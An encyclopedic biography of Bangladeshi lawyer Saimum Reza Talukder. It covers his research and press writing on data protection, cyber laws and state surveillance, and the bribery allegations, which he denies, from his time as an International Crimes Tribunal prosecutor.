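# Saimum Reza Talukder: Bangladeshi lawyer and cyber-law researcher

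## Legal education, bar enrolment and university research

Md Saimum Reza Talukder is a Bangladeshi lawyer and law lecturer who has written on data protection, online speech and state surveillance. From October 2024 to March 2026 he was a prosecutor at the International Crimes Tribunal, a Bangladeshi court for crimes against humanity. His resignation coincided with a report in the newspaper Prothom Alo, *Prosecutor sought Tk 10m for bail in ICT case, recordings show*, which said, based on audio recordings, that he had asked a detained politician's family for 10 million taka (about USD 82,000) to secure the man's bail. He denies the allegation, and the tribunal's inquiry was unfinished at the end of October 2026, according to the news site bdnews24.com in *দেশ ছেড়েছেন সাবেক প্রসিকিউটর সাইমুম?* (2026).

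### Degrees and the bar

Talukder earned his bachelor's and master's degrees in law (LL.B. and LL.M.) at the University of Chittagong in Bangladesh. He also holds a specialised master's in Law and Digital Technologies from Leiden University in the Netherlands. BRAC University, where he later taught, also lists a postgraduate diploma in Social Innovation in a Digital Context from Lund University in Sweden and a diploma in Economic, Social and Development Rights from the Kathmandu School of Law in Nepal. The Leiden degree is the closest to his later work, since nearly everything he has published concerns the law of digital technology.

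Neither BRAC University's profile of him nor the Open Society University Network's, *Md Saimum Talukder*, gives a year for any of his degrees, his enrolment at the bar or his first teaching post. (The network is an international group of universities.) The only firm date is 2017, when he was studying at Leiden. The newspaper The Daily Star's author page, *Md Saimum Reza Talukder*, describes him in one line as both an advocate in the Judge Court in Dhaka and a current student at Leiden. He had therefore enrolled as an advocate before he finished the Dutch degree, probably by 2017 or soon after. The description can't be used to date later events, because the newspaper still prints it above an article of February 2024, when he had already been a lecturer for some time.

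An advocate in Bangladesh is a lawyer enrolled with the Bangladesh Bar Council, the profession's licensing body. To enrol, a law graduate ordinarily spends six months as the pupil of an experienced advocate and then has to pass multiple-choice, written and oral examinations. Enrolled advocates may appear in the courts below the Supreme Court, including the district-level Judge Court, where Talukder practised. To appear in the High Court Division, the lower of the Supreme Court's two divisions, an advocate normally needs two years of practice and then a separate permission. Neither of Talukder's academic profiles lists that permission.

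He is also a member of the Dhaka District Bar Association, the local body for lawyers who work at the Dhaka courts. Membership is not a further qualification, since the Bar Council licenses lawyers for the whole country, and it is poor evidence of how much he worked in those courts. Prothom Alo described him as an academic by profession who had little trial experience before the tribunal appointed him.

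### The post at BRAC University

Talukder was a Senior Lecturer in the School of Law. BRAC University's profile still describes him as "currently" in the post, but this is not evidence that he still holds it, because the profile is old. It describes a three-country study published in November 2023 as work that the partners "will conduct". If the profile predates the study, he was already a Senior Lecturer before the end of 2023.

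He had the same title in May 2024, when he spoke at the study's launch in Colombo. By March 2026 Prothom Alo was referring to the job in the past tense, and he told the paper that he had been thinking of returning to academia, "my previous profession". Whether he has since gone back to teaching is unclear.

Little is on record about Talukder's teaching, but *Road to a safer digital future*, by a student reporter named Tasin, covers a campus discussion on cyber security at which Talukder spoke alongside Tasnuva Shelly, a Supreme Court advocate. It was held on 22 October of an unstated year. The two discussed the legal framework, its ethical problems and ways for students to protect their personal data. Tasin quotes Shelly and a student but not Talukder. Shelly said that Bangladeshi banks often turn to law firms in Singapore or Hong Kong because the law at home is inadequate, and that the country's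 law schools need to produce more specialists, which helps explain why a law school would want someone with Talukder's training.

### The laws in his field

Bangladesh has repeatedly rewritten its cyber laws, and much of the debate has been about whether each new version changed anything. Section 57 of the first, the Information and Communication Technology Act 2006, criminalised several loosely defined kinds of online speech. Critics objected that the wording could cover ordinary criticism of the government. Parliament removed the section in 2018, when it passed the Digital Security Act, but let pending cases continue. The Centre for Governance Studies (2024), a Bangladeshi think tank, was still calling the 2006 act a "zombie" law six years later.

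The 2018 act drew the same objection. For its report *Press Freedom in Bangladesh*, TrialWatch, the trial-monitoring arm of the Clooney Foundation for Justice, worked with the same think tank to examine 222 cases under the act. The cases involved 396 journalists and 451 separate incidents of criminalisation. The researchers looked only at journalists, so the figures do not measure how often the authorities used the act against other people.

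In 2023 the government replaced the Digital Security Act with the Cyber Security Act. According to an opinion article in The Daily Star, *From censorship to chaos, we must steer clear of the extremes*, the stated aim was to reduce misuse by softening penalties and changing some provisions. Amnesty International's *Repackaging Repression* (2024) objects to the new law's speech offences, powers of arrest and powers to block content.

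The government that had passed both acts fell in August 2024. In 2025 an interim government under Muhammad Yunus introduced a Cyber Security Ordinance, which TrialWatch judged still carried significant risks. The president can issue an ordinance while no parliament is sitting, but it lapses unless the next parliament approves it. After the election of February 2026, the new parliament passed its own Cyber Security Act. Speakers at a digital rights conference that April complained that the act and several related laws had been passed quickly and without adequate consultation, according to Dhaka Tribune's *Digital laws passed recently pose risks to freedom of expression and privacy* (2026).

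Data protection law, which limits how states and companies may collect, use and share information about identifiable people, came much later. Before 2025 the rules were scattered across the Constitution, the cyber laws and separate guidelines for banks and telecom operators, as the law firm Legal Counsel explained in its *News Bulletin Issue 26 December 2025* (2025). The government produced drafts of a general law, and Talukder publicly opposed one of them. At an online discussion, which The Daily Star reported in *Choosing control over protection*, he said that the draft "can be a threat to people's right to privacy" and could be used against the government's critics. He also said it was so unclear about the government organisations involved that it could weaken the state's own cyber security.

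The interim government issued the Personal Data Protection Ordinance on 9 October 2025. Most of it took effect at once, except the section on chief data officers and the sections on complaints and offences, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Bangladesh’s unconventional data privacy Ordinance*. Companies and public bodies therefore had duties before the provisions for dealing with breaches were in force. The government amended the ordinance early in 2026, and by late April parliament had passed a Personal Data Protection Act and a National Data Management Act. Iftekharuzzaman, the executive director of the anti-corruption group Transparency International Bangladesh, raised concerns about both, Dhaka Tribune reported.

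The government justifies the new system largely by pointing to a single supervisor, the National Data Governance Authority. A special assistant in the interim government told a seminar that the authority, the country's first, would oversee the collection, protection and processing of data and hold those who exchange it accountable, according to the state news agency BSS. The government has also written drafts of a national policy on artificial intelligence and published one of them in 2024.

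### Research roles and publications

BRAC University lists three research activities for Talukder, two of them memberships of working groups. One is the Artificial Intelligence Working Group, an initiative of the Hannah Arendt Center for Politics and Humanities at Bard College in New York State, supported by the Open Society University Network. On its page *AI Working Group*, the center traces the group's concerns to its 2010 conference on what happens to the search for meaning once machines are better than people at the things that make them human. The group asks whether the economy will still need people, whether art will remain a human ability, and what will happen to democracy when machines can predict and control behaviour.

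The last of these is close to Talukder's own interests, since he has written in the press about the use of algorithms in politics. After the release of ChatGPT, the center also planned a summit in Vienna, where participants were to work on a joint policy statement. The planned sessions covered American and European regulation, deepfakes, AI safety, and content moderation and the suppression of dissent as forms of election interference. The center does not name Talukder on the page, and the evidence of his membership comes from the two academic profiles, neither of which describes what he did there.

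A consortium of Bangladeshi and international non-governmental organisations set up his other working group, the Bangladesh Internet Freedom Working Group. The group aims to promote free expression and access to information online across the Indo-Pacific by supporting civil society, building networks and influencing government policy. This work is more advocacy than research, and it is relevant to the third item on the list because Talukder was campaigning on internet regulation at about the time he was studying it.

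BRAC University calls Talukder the lead researcher of "Cybersecurity, Social Media and Information Regulation: Unpacking Sub-Regional Trend in South Asia", a study that the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, coordinated and paid for. BRAC's School of Law was to cover Bangladesh, the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi was to cover India, and the research organisation LIRNEasia was to cover Sri Lanka. Given this division, the university may mean that he led the Bangladeshi part.

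No report appeared under that title. The Centre for Communication Governance's *Social Media Regulation and the Rule of Law* (2023) has the same funder, the same three institutions and the same three countries, and is almost certainly the same project. CLJ Malaysia published it as a book under the same title in 2024. The library record lists the three institutions as authors and no individuals, so it is unclear which findings or sentences are Talukder's.

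The partners asked how the three countries regulate social media and whether they do it in keeping with the rule of law. They mapped three bodies of rules:

- the rules on when a platform is liable for what its users post
- the technology regulations that affect how platforms run and whether people can reach them
- the speech laws aimed at users themselves

They then used case studies to see how the authorities applied these rules, and assessed the results against the principles of participation in law-making, separation of powers, checks and balances, transparency and fair application. This method can show that a government's powers lack a safeguard, but it is less suited to showing how often officials abuse those powers, which would require case counts such as TrialWatch's.

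Several of the findings appear in LIRNEasia's *Social Media Regulation and the Rule of Law* (2024), an account of the Colombo launch. Bangladesh and India both give platforms a "safe harbour", which means a company that meets certain conditions is not liable for its users' posts. Recent legislation in both countries has tended to weaken that protection. This affects users as well as companies, because a platform that can be punished for leaving a post up but not for deleting it has a strong incentive to delete lawful posts that look doubtful.

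The partners' more serious finding is that in all three countries the executive can block content, suspend internet access and demand user data without effective oversight from courts or parliament. Governments often justify this on grounds of state security, and the offences they rely on are so broad and vague that they have curtailed lawful speech. The digital rights organisation EngageMedia, which republished the report as *Social Media Regulation and the Rule of Law* (2024), summarised its overall conclusion as a lack of balance, with the three systems concentrating on controlling the flow of information, often at the expense of citizens' rights.

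The partners proposed precise definitions of online harm and narrower national security exceptions. They wanted a judge to approve restrictions beforehand and a court to be able to review them afterwards, along with independent oversight, public disclosure and fair hearings. They also wanted platforms held more accountable for users' safety. These aims conflict somewhat, because the state usually has to enforce platforms' duties, and the partners warn throughout the rest of the report about how these states use such powers. The proposed safeguards are meant to address that risk, but they depend on courts and regulators that are willing to oppose a government.

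Some speakers at the launch doubted that better law would be enough. Saritha Irugalbandara of the Sri Lankan group Hashtag Generation asked how a statute could protect a woman or child who cannot go to a police station because of class, ethnicity, religion or language. Bhavani Fonseka, a lawyer at Sri Lanka's Centre for Policy Alternatives, said that "complete reliance on the law is also not enough". Talukder sat on the same panel, but LIRNEasia does not report his remarks. In April 2026, activists in Dhaka complained about hasty law-making. Their complaint is close to one of the study's tests, participation in law-making, so the change of government had not settled that issue.

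Talukder alone wrote the book chapter *Digital Constitutionalism in Bangladesh to Protect Right to Privacy in the Big Data Regime*, which Springer published in July 2023 as chapter 18 of *The Constitutional Law of Bangladesh*. Digital constitutionalism is the idea that constitutional limits on power and guarantees of rights should also apply in the digital world, where private companies hold much of the power. Big data means very large collections of information, often about people's behaviour, that software analyses to find patterns or predict choices.

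Article 43 of the Constitution of Bangladesh protects the privacy of the home and of correspondence, subject to reasonable restrictions by law. Its drafters in 1972 had searches and opened letters in mind, but a company or ministry can now build a detailed profile of someone from purchases, locations and contacts without entering a house or reading a message. When the chapter came out, Bangladesh would not have a general data protection law for another two years, so anyone arguing for a right against such profiling had to start from the Constitution.

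## Newspaper articles on data, privacy and surveillance

Talukder began calling for a general data protection law in 2017, six years before the book chapter came out. He did so mostly in The Daily Star, where his author page lists nine opinion articles. He published four between July 2017 and February 2018, four in 2021 and one in February 2024. The page leaves out a joint article from 2023 that he signed with ten other people.

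### Voter data and elections

The first article, *Big data, algorithm and our next election*, came out on 31 July 2017. Talukder starts from Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that gathered personal data and used software to predict people's behaviour. The company became notorious only in March 2018, when newspapers reported how it had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users.

Talukder writes that people leave a constant record of themselves through phones, televisions and cameras, and give more data to platforms such as Facebook, which can sell it to governments or companies. The passport office, the national identity authority and the mobile operators hold further records, which hackers could steal. Software can combine all this data to predict what a person will decide and suggest how to change the decision. A party with these predictions, he argues, can aim propaganda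 at voters through social media and gain an undue advantage over its rivals.

He then turned to Bangladesh, where he expected a general election in 2019. Internet access was spreading to the upazilas (subdistricts), and social media had already been influential in 2013, during the Shahbag protests in Dhaka and a gathering of the Islamist group Hefazat. He worried that a political party might collect data from social media, buy it from companies or hack government servers. He also worried that a party might misuse police surveillance technology, which in practice only a party in power could easily do.

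Existing law offered little protection against this. Talukder cites Articles 39 and 43 of the Constitution, on free expression and privacy, and scattered provisions in the technology, anti-terrorism and money-laundering statutes. He says none of these required data collectors to state a specific purpose, collect only the data needed for it, obtain informed consent or delete the data after a certain time. They neither limited what police and companies could collect nor provided for a supervisor. He therefore wanted a clearly worded data protection law before the election, with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as a possible model.

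The weakest step in Talukder's argument is the claim that such software predicts behaviour "with near accuracy". Cambridge Analytica had a commercial interest in people believing this. Talukder also repeats the belief that its software helped the Brexit campaign, but Britain's Information Commissioner concluded in 2020 that the firm had not been involved beyond some early enquiries. His conclusion doesn't depend on either claim, because a governing party that could look up voters' phone and identity records would have an unfair advantage even if its predictions were poor.

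Enforcement is a bigger problem for him. A party willing to hack a server or borrow police equipment would probably also break a data protection law, so the supervisor would have to be independent of the government. He doesn't explain how to achieve that. Bangladesh held its December 2018 and January 2024 elections without a general data protection law.

### What he wanted the law to contain

Twelve days after the election article, Talukder argued for a law on broader grounds in *Reclaiming our privacy in the age of Big Data*. He cites unnamed studies that valued all of one person's data at USD 1,000 to 3,000, and he blames this value for the scale of collection. He considers the state a worse holder of data than a company because it collects under legal powers and citizens often have no effective way to challenge the order.

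He called for a specialised data protection law and for "tech-neutral" laws, whose wording still works when the technology changes. He also wanted the Constitution's idea of privacy updated to cover data.

Talukder calls personal data "our property" and also treats its protection as part of a fundamental right. These two grounds for his demands don't fit together well. An owner can sell property, and most people already give their data away by accepting a platform's terms, so an ownership rule could change little for them. A contact list or a message also concerns more than one person, and it is unclear who would own it. The GDPR, his own model, gives people rights over data about them without making them its owners.

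The most detailed version of his demands is *With a new data protection act on the cards, time for a reality check*, from 9 September 2021, when the government was drafting a law. He puts many of them as questions to the government, so the article is more of a checklist than a proposal. It covers:

- consent before anyone collects personal data, unlike the registration of mobile SIM cards, when phone companies' agents took customers' biometric data because the government had asked for it
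- different levels of access within the government, so that police, for example, would need a court's permission to see data from sensitive lawsuits
- rights to see, correct, move and delete one's data and to hear about a breach, with restrictions on automated processing
- security rules for individual machines, for the connections between them and for the software they run
- an accountable "data controller", perhaps with judges monitoring the work

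A data controller under the GDPR is any organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Talukder asks how the government would appoint the controller, so he seems to mean an official or a regulator by the term.

Talukder also made a commercial argument for stronger data protection. In 2015, in a case brought by the Austrian campaigner Maximillian Schrems, the European Union's highest court struck down the agreement under which thousands of companies sent Europeans' data to the United States, because American protection fell short of the European standard. Talukder warned that Bangladeshi companies could face similar trouble if Bangladesh's law was too weak. This argument was useful because the government wanted a digital export industry and had shown less interest in privacy.

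The 2025 ordinance met his main demand, eight years after he first made it. DigiBangla Tech's *Clarification and Further Engagement on PDPO and NDGO*, which defends the new rules, describes them as based on consent, another of his demands. It is less clear whether the rules restrain the state. In January 2026, The Daily Star (2026) was still reporting arguments that the law could enable surveillance instead of protecting people.

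### Storing data inside Bangladesh

Talukder objected mainly to the 2021 plan's use of data localisation, which requires data about a country's citizens to be stored in that country. The draft law required at least one working copy to be kept in Bangladesh, according to Global Voices' *Bangladesh’s upcoming Data Protection Act may suppress, not protect, citizens rights* (2021). The draft also reportedly exempted certain state agencies from the law and shielded some officials from prosecution.

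He thought localisation would give the state control over a network that had worked without borders. He cited Russia, where a court had recently fined Google more than USD 40,000 for refusing to store users' data locally. He also thought localisation would make the data less safe, because Bangladesh had few data centres and hackers would know where to attack, whereas the large technology companies spread their data over many servers. Global Voices reported this security argument the following month, together with his warning that the rules put journalists' sources and human rights defenders at risk. Both points are in his September article, so the comments may not come from a separate interview.

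At an event covered in The Daily Star's *Draft data protection ACT*, the state minister Zunaid Ahmed Palak said, "We want to secure our citizens' data," and the foreign secretary, Masud Bin Momen, called data sovereignty the centre of the debate. The government's position has some merit. A Bangladeshi court has trouble enforcing an order against a server abroad, and Talukder himself mentions Edward Snowden's disclosures about American and British mass surveillance, which are a good reason to worry about data stored in those countries. He also accepts that local storage might suit critical systems. According to The Daily Star's *Data frontiers*, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, notes that some forms of localisation are seen as useful and others as barriers to the digital economy.

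His security argument is weaker than it first appears. A company that must keep one copy of its data in Bangladesh can still keep others elsewhere, so the rule doesn't force it to store all its data in one place, although each extra copy is another target. He also wants the locations of data centres kept secret, and cites the theft of USD 81 million from Bangladesh Bank, the central bank. But those thieves broke in over a computer network, so hiding a building's address would not have stopped them.

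The argument about state control is stronger. Local storage might have protected Bangladeshis from foreign governments, but it would have exposed them to more surveillance by their own, because the police need only one copy within reach and the draft did little to restrain them. At the same event Huma Khan, a human rights adviser to the United Nations in Bangladesh, objected to a clause that let the government direct the official in charge of the law on grounds such as state security and public order. She said similar provisions in the Digital Security Act had led to abuse.

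The government appears to have given up most of the idea. According to DigiBangla Tech, the 2025 rules require only that digital platforms remain under the jurisdiction of Bangladeshi courts.

### Police powers and journalists' phones

Talukder had been writing about the Digital Security Act since before it was law. In *Uncertainties Abound*, published on 4 February 2018, he complained that the cabinet had approved a draft he could not find online, and he had to work from the version of 2017. (The byline calls him a Senior Lecturer at BRAC University, so he was in that post nearly six years earlier than the university's own profile can establish.)

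He wrote that the draft failed to define "security", "cybersecurity" or "cybercrime" comprehensively and was unclear about jurisdiction. He asked whose law would apply if a hacker in Brazil went through a computer in South Korea and a private network in Greece to break into a British resident's website, hosted in the Netherlands, and infected computers in Bangladesh, the United States and Germany. Better drafting would only partly answer that question, because Bangladesh could claim jurisdiction over the hacker in its own statute and still need the other countries' help to get the evidence.

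His main complaint was the lack of "digital due process", the principle that officials must follow established legal rules when they interfere with someone's rights online. He wanted limits on the purposes for which the state could use data, and wanted judges to ask whether a restriction on online speech was lawful and necessary and had a legitimate aim. He also complained that the draft left out several kinds of cybercrime, including "sexting". This fits poorly with the rest of the article, because a longer list of offences would have given the police more grounds for arrest.

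He returned to the subject after the arrest of Rozina Islam, a journalist known for exposing corruption in the health sector. On 17 May 2021 officials held her for five hours at the government secretariat in Dhaka before handing her to the police, according to Dhaka Courier. The Business Standard's *Leaked 'conversation'*, which puts the detention at six hours, reported that they took her phone by force and made her give them the password. A health ministry official filed a case under the Official Secrets Act of 1923, a British colonial-era law never before used against a journalist in independent Bangladesh. Human Rights Watch's *Bangladesh* put the possible sentence at up to 14 years in prison, or death.

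Two days after Islam's arrest, The Daily Star published Talukder's "The colonial hangover of official secrecy", illustrated with a picture of her. He opens by saying that Bangladesh, India and Pakistan share a colonial legacy of repressive laws. "Self-incrimination through forced revelations of journalistic data" followed on 25 May. In that article he doesn't mention Islam, but he asks whether the state can make a journalist unlock a phone.

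Talukder argues that journalists' data needs stronger protection than ordinary personal data, because a phone seized over one alleged offence also contains information about other confidential sources. He relies on the Constitution's privacy guarantee in Article 43 and on Article 35(4), under which nobody accused of an offence can be compelled to be a witness against himself. He also cites an April 2021 European Court of Human Rights ruling in favour of Natalia Sedletska, a Ukrainian journalist whose phone data the authorities had sought.

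Against these he sets three Bangladeshi statutes:

- Section 43 of the Digital Security Act let police seize devices and obtain data if they had reason to believe that someone might destroy the evidence.
- The Telecommunication Act 2001 let the telecom regulator's inspector examine records in certain cases.
- Section 8 of the Official Secrets Act, which he misdates to 1932, obliged people to give information about a suspected offence on demand.

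He asks whether the courts should declare these provisions unconstitutional.

The health minister accused Islam of photographing secret documents about buying vaccines. Mahmudul Haque, a journalism lecturer, told the news agency UNB that vaccine purchases can't be a national security secret. Even if the minister was right, Talukder's argument about privacy holds. The police would have had reason to look for the photographs quickly, since a suspect can wipe a phone in seconds, and Talukder accepts that investigators sometimes need access to data. But they could have taken the phone and left it locked until a judge decided what they could search for, which would have preserved the evidence without exposing all her other sources.

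His argument about self-incrimination is weaker. Article 35(4) covers a person "accused of any offence", so it may not help a journalist whom the police question only as a witness. A court would also have to decide whether giving a password counts as testifying against oneself when the photographs already exist, and American state courts have disagreed on this. In the main Bangladeshi precedent he cites, the court struck down an ordinance that let people suspected of corruption disclose it to a commission, which is quite different from searching a phone.

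He also compares section 43 to the film *Minority Report* because it let police arrest someone they believed was about to commit a crime. He says this destroyed the principle that a crime requires both an act and a guilty mind. That confuses arrest with guilt, because a court still has to find both elements before it convicts. The Code of Criminal Procedure has also long let police arrest people to prevent certain offences.

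By August 2023 the government was planning to replace the Digital Security Act. Talukder and ten co-authors objected in *Cyber Security Act will not stop criminalising freedom of expression* (Ullah, Mahmud and colleagues, 2023) that the new law would keep nearly all the old provisions. Bail would still be unavailable under at least six sections. They asked the government to consult journalists, lawyers and rights groups before parliament voted, and to release everyone imprisoned under the old act.

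Parliament passed the replacement the following month. Amnesty International found that 58 of its 59 provisions came from the old act, some with minor or procedural changes, and that only two of the changes made after the draft was made public were substantive. CPJ, a press freedom group, reported that the interim government later repealed the new act. But Global Voices' *Bangladesh interim government's 'right' to uninterrupted internet access is a sham* (2025) reports that critics of the next draft again complained about broad police powers.

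Talukder's last listed article, "Communication surveillance versus right to privacy: Where do our laws stand?", appeared on 4 February 2024. It opens with Pegasus, spyware that can be secretly installed on a phone. Global Network Initiative (2017) called section 97(Ka) of the Telecommunication Act the only statutory basis for the government's surveillance powers. The section let the government authorise intelligence and police officers to record users' communications on grounds of national security or public order. The same grounds can justify restrictions under Article 43, but neither term has a legal definition, according to The Daily Star's *Beyond the Shadows*.

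*The quest for a legally permissible approach to surveillance*, in The Business Standard, recounts that the home minister told parliament about the government's plans for an integrated "Lawful Interception System" for phones and the internet. An article in The Daily Star's law pages objects that the law allowed interception but there was still no discussion of how judges would oversee it. Talukder had called for surveillance to require a judge's approval as early as November 2017, in an article about refugees.

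### The Rohingya articles

That article, *How 'humanitarian technology' can help deal with Rohingya crisis*, is about the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority who had fled Myanmar in large numbers that August. Talukder praised the satellite images and phone videos that documented the attacks on them. But Bangladesh had no data protection law and was collecting the refugees' biometric data with a private company's software. He feared that a leak could endanger them if they went home. He wrote that any surveillance of them should be strictly targeted and authorised by a judge. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reprinted the article two days later.

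The other, *Will vaccine nationalism lead to the exclusion of Rohingya refugees?* (2021; republished by Inter Press Service), has little to do with technology. He argued that the constitutional rights to life and equality before the law should also cover refugees, and that Bangladesh should therefore include them in its Covid-19 vaccination plans. Bangladesh later did so, as UN News reported in *Rohingya refugees receive first COVID vaccinations in Bangladesh*.

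### Remarks on artificial intelligence

Talukder wrote mostly about data and the software that sorts it. In the election article, for instance, he wrote about data mining and algorithms and did not mention artificial intelligence. He discussed AI by name in three of the articles, all published before ChatGPT was released.

He is most direct in the August 2017 article, where he says that states and companies use AI to profile people based on presumptions about their behaviour and personality, and that AI is "perpetuating discrimination and racism". As examples, he cites criticism of Google's AI for anti-Semitism and for charging different prices in different places. The pricing example is a poor one because a shop can vary its prices by location without AI.

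In the 2018 article he contrasted the government's enthusiasm for Sophia, a humanoid robot that had visited Bangladesh, with a draft Digital Security Act that did not address AI. He did not say how the act should have covered it. He was more specific in September 2021, when he discussed state agencies that use AI to identify risks or set development priorities. He wrote that such uses must be regulated and transparent, must not discriminate in choosing whom to target, and must include a way to hold someone accountable when things go wrong.

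Talukder again proposed a data protection law, as he had for voter profiling. None of the three articles proposes a separate AI law, an AI regulator or duties on the companies that build AI. A data protection law can limit the personal information that goes into a system, but it would do little about, for example, a fabricated news report generated without any voter's data.

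## Prosecutor at the International Crimes Tribunal, 2024 to 2026

Eight months after Talukder's last article in The Daily Star, the interim government made him a prosecutor at the International Crimes Tribunal. Despite its name, the tribunal operates under a 1973 Bangladeshi law. It tries crimes against humanity, which are grave acts, such as murder, committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. Sheikh Hasina's government set up the tribunal in 2010 to try people accused of supporting the Pakistani army's crimes in the 1971 war of independence. Those trials led to six executions, and critics complained of weak evidence, political bias and collusion between prosecutors and judges, as Human Rights Watch recounts. In August 2024 protesters overthrew Hasina after a crackdown that killed more than 800 people. The interim government then reconstituted the tribunal, revised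 its definitions of crimes and began using it to prosecute Hasina and members of her party, the Awami League.

### Appointment and casework

The government appointed Talukder on 7 October 2024, according to bdnews24.com's *Govt appoints 5 more prosecutors to International Crimes Tribunal* (2024). The New Nation's *ICT prosecutor Reza resigns* gives 8 October as the date he joined. The first is probably the date of the order and the second his first day at work. The chief prosecutor, Tajul Islam, and four others had been in their posts since September, and the government added five more later in October, making a team of eleven.

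He held the rank of assistant attorney general. Prothom Alo called him an expert on internet governance and security. He had limited trial experience, unlike four of the next five recruits, who were Supreme Court lawyers.

The New Nation says he handled cases about alleged crimes in the Rampura neighbourhood of Dhaka and in the districts of Lakshmipur and Mymensingh. He was also one of the prosecutors on a case from the city of Chattogram, which later led to the allegation against him. It is unclear whether he examined witnesses, argued in court or mostly prepared papers.

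No published account connects Talukder with the prosecution's digital evidence, though it would have been the obvious use for his training. Tanvir Hassan Zoha, a forensic expert and the fifth recruit of late October, explained the prosecution's methods to The Financial Express in February 2025. They included deepfake-detection software, frame-by-frame video analysis and audio-frequency testing. As a lawyer rather than a technician, Talukder may have advised on whether such material was admissible, but that is a guess.

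He kept up his older interests while he was a prosecutor. George Mason University's *Human Rights, Science, and Technology Webinar Series* lists him on a panel about the infrastructure of digital repression, platform accountability and the role of foreign technology companies. It describes him as both a prosecutor and a Senior Lecturer at BRAC University. He may have kept the lectureship for a time, or the organisers may have used an old biography.

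### The reported recordings and his denial

On 10 March 2026 Prothom Alo and Netra News, an investigative news site, jointly reported on recordings of WhatsApp calls in which, they said, Talukder asked the family of a detained former member of parliament for 10 million taka to secure the man's release on bail. Talukder told the outlets, "It is not true." He said that no single prosecutor could arrange bail, because everything went through the chief prosecutor.

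The outlets checked the recordings against call logs and Talukder's voice, but gave no further detail. Logs can confirm that calls took place when the family said they did, and a voice comparison can help identify the speaker, but neither can rule out that someone edited the audio. Independent checks matter because the recordings came from the defendant's side, which would benefit if the prosecution lost credibility.

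The defendant, ABM Fazle Karim Chowdhury, served five terms as the Awami League member for Chattogram-6. Police arrested him in September 2024. (Dhaka Tribune's *Tk 1cr bribe demand* (2026) puts the arrest a year later, but Prothom Alo printed a photograph, dated 24 September 2024, of him under police escort.) He first appeared before the tribunal in February 2025 over the killing of three people during protests in Chattogram on 16 July 2024. The investigation later expanded to deaths on 18 July. By March 2026 the tribunal had held him for more than a year without charge. He was also under arrest in ordinary criminal cases, so bail from the tribunal alone might not have freed him.

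The family says Talukder first contacted them in April 2025. They allege that he offered to help with bail and with getting a copy of the investigation report in exchange for money. Nobody recorded those early conversations. The family also alleges that he later suggested paying an investigation officer who, he claimed, had already taken bribes from a religious organisation. The officer and the organisation deny this.

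Later in 2025 the family began to record the calls, and one relative kept a log, listing 26 contacts from Talukder and at least 14 requests for money. Both totals rely on the family's account because they did not record every call.

On 11 December 2025 the family applied to the tribunal for urgent medical treatment for Chowdhury. They say that Talukder phoned about ten minutes later and suggested that the application would need a payment to succeed. They have no recording of that call, but they recorded another the same evening. The speaker, whom the outlets identify as Talukder, mentions an expectation of "one", which the family took to mean one crore (10 million). That recording is ambiguous by itself, but Prothom Alo reports that the speaker named the full sum in a call the following February.

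In the December recording, the speaker also reportedly describes internal prosecution meetings, says that the police are not finding anything and claims that they want to "frame" Chowdhury. If the remark is authentic, it raises questions about the strength of the case as well as one prosecutor's conduct.

A week later members of the family met Tajul Islam and played him the recording, but did not give him a copy. He took Talukder off the case but let him stay at the tribunal. Tajul Islam confirmed to Prothom Alo that he had received the allegation, but said he could not act against a prosecutor without evidence and had no power to appoint or dismiss one. Talukder denied that the chief prosecutor had raised corruption with him, and said he could not remember being taken off the case.

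Prothom Alo also quotes a call of 29 December, in which the speaker says that the chief prosecutor claimed to have audio and may have been bluffing. He then warns the family to be careful about phone security. The family believes that Talukder, who had written about state surveillance for years, assumed that officials had intercepted the calls, and that he did not suspect the people he was talking to. He has denied the whole allegation.

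The Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP) won the election of 12 February 2026, and the new government soon replaced Tajul Islam with Aminul Islam, a lawyer aligned with the party. In a recording from 24 February, the speaker reportedly says he will return to the case and argue for bail. He repeats the figure of one crore and asks for an advance of 1 million taka (about USD 8,200) in cash. Two days later he reportedly discusses whether the family should pay part of the money then or all of it once the work is done.

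That afternoon a relative sent several recordings to the new law minister, Md Asaduzzaman. In another call, according to Prothom Alo, the speaker says the minister has threatened to have him arrested. Talukder denies that the minister threatened him and says they spoke only about his return to academia. The minister declined to comment. The family says it never paid a bribe or intended to, and that it kept talking to Talukder to collect evidence.

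### The resignation

Talukder resigned on 9 March 2026, and the law ministry accepted his resignation and relieved him the same day, according to BSS's *One prosecutor relieved from ICT, two new appointed* (2026). He told The New Nation that he had applied a few days earlier to leave and return to his old profession, and told Prothom Alo that his resignation was unrelated to the allegation.

The dates don't show whether that is right. He left the day before the newspaper report, but a private television channel broadcast some of the audio on 9 March, according to Dhaka Tribune, and the law minister had reportedly held recordings since late February. If he applied a few days before 9 March, he did so before the publicity but probably after the minister heard about the matter.

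Aminul Islam's accounts of the departure have varied. In March he told Prothom Alo that he was unaware of the episode and that, as far as he knew, Talukder wanted to return to university teaching. In April he told reporters that his office had questioned Talukder after learning of the issue, and that Talukder had then resigned voluntarily. In July he told the Bangla newspaper Manab Zamin that Talukder had lost his duties as soon as the complaint arrived, which may refer to Talukder's removal from the Chowdhury case the previous December.

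Talukder repeated his denial on Facebook. "This is completely false," he wrote, adding that he had not asked anyone for such an amount, according to DigiBanglaTech's *Saimum Reza Talukdar Temporarily Suspended by BNP ICT Forum Amid Allegations* (2026). Dhaka Tribune reports that he also called the clips fabricated and part of a smear campaign. The BNP ICT Forum, which suspended him, is a technology group associated with the governing party. The "ICT" in its name stands for information and communication technology, not International Crimes Tribunal.

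### The inquiry

Aminul Islam announced an internal investigation on 10 March. He called the allegation serious and said legal action would follow if someone submitted a formal complaint, according to BSS's *Work above all temptations or step aside* (2026). The same day, his office formed a five-member fact-finding committee, which he headed, to find out whether anyone in the prosecution team, or any other responsible person, had been involved in unethical activities. Four members began work on 11 March while the fifth was ill, Daily Observer's *Body formed to probe bribery allegation against ex-ICT prosecutor* (2026) reported. According to BSS, Aminul Islam now promised legal action if the committee found any allegation proven. He did not mention a formal complaint this time.

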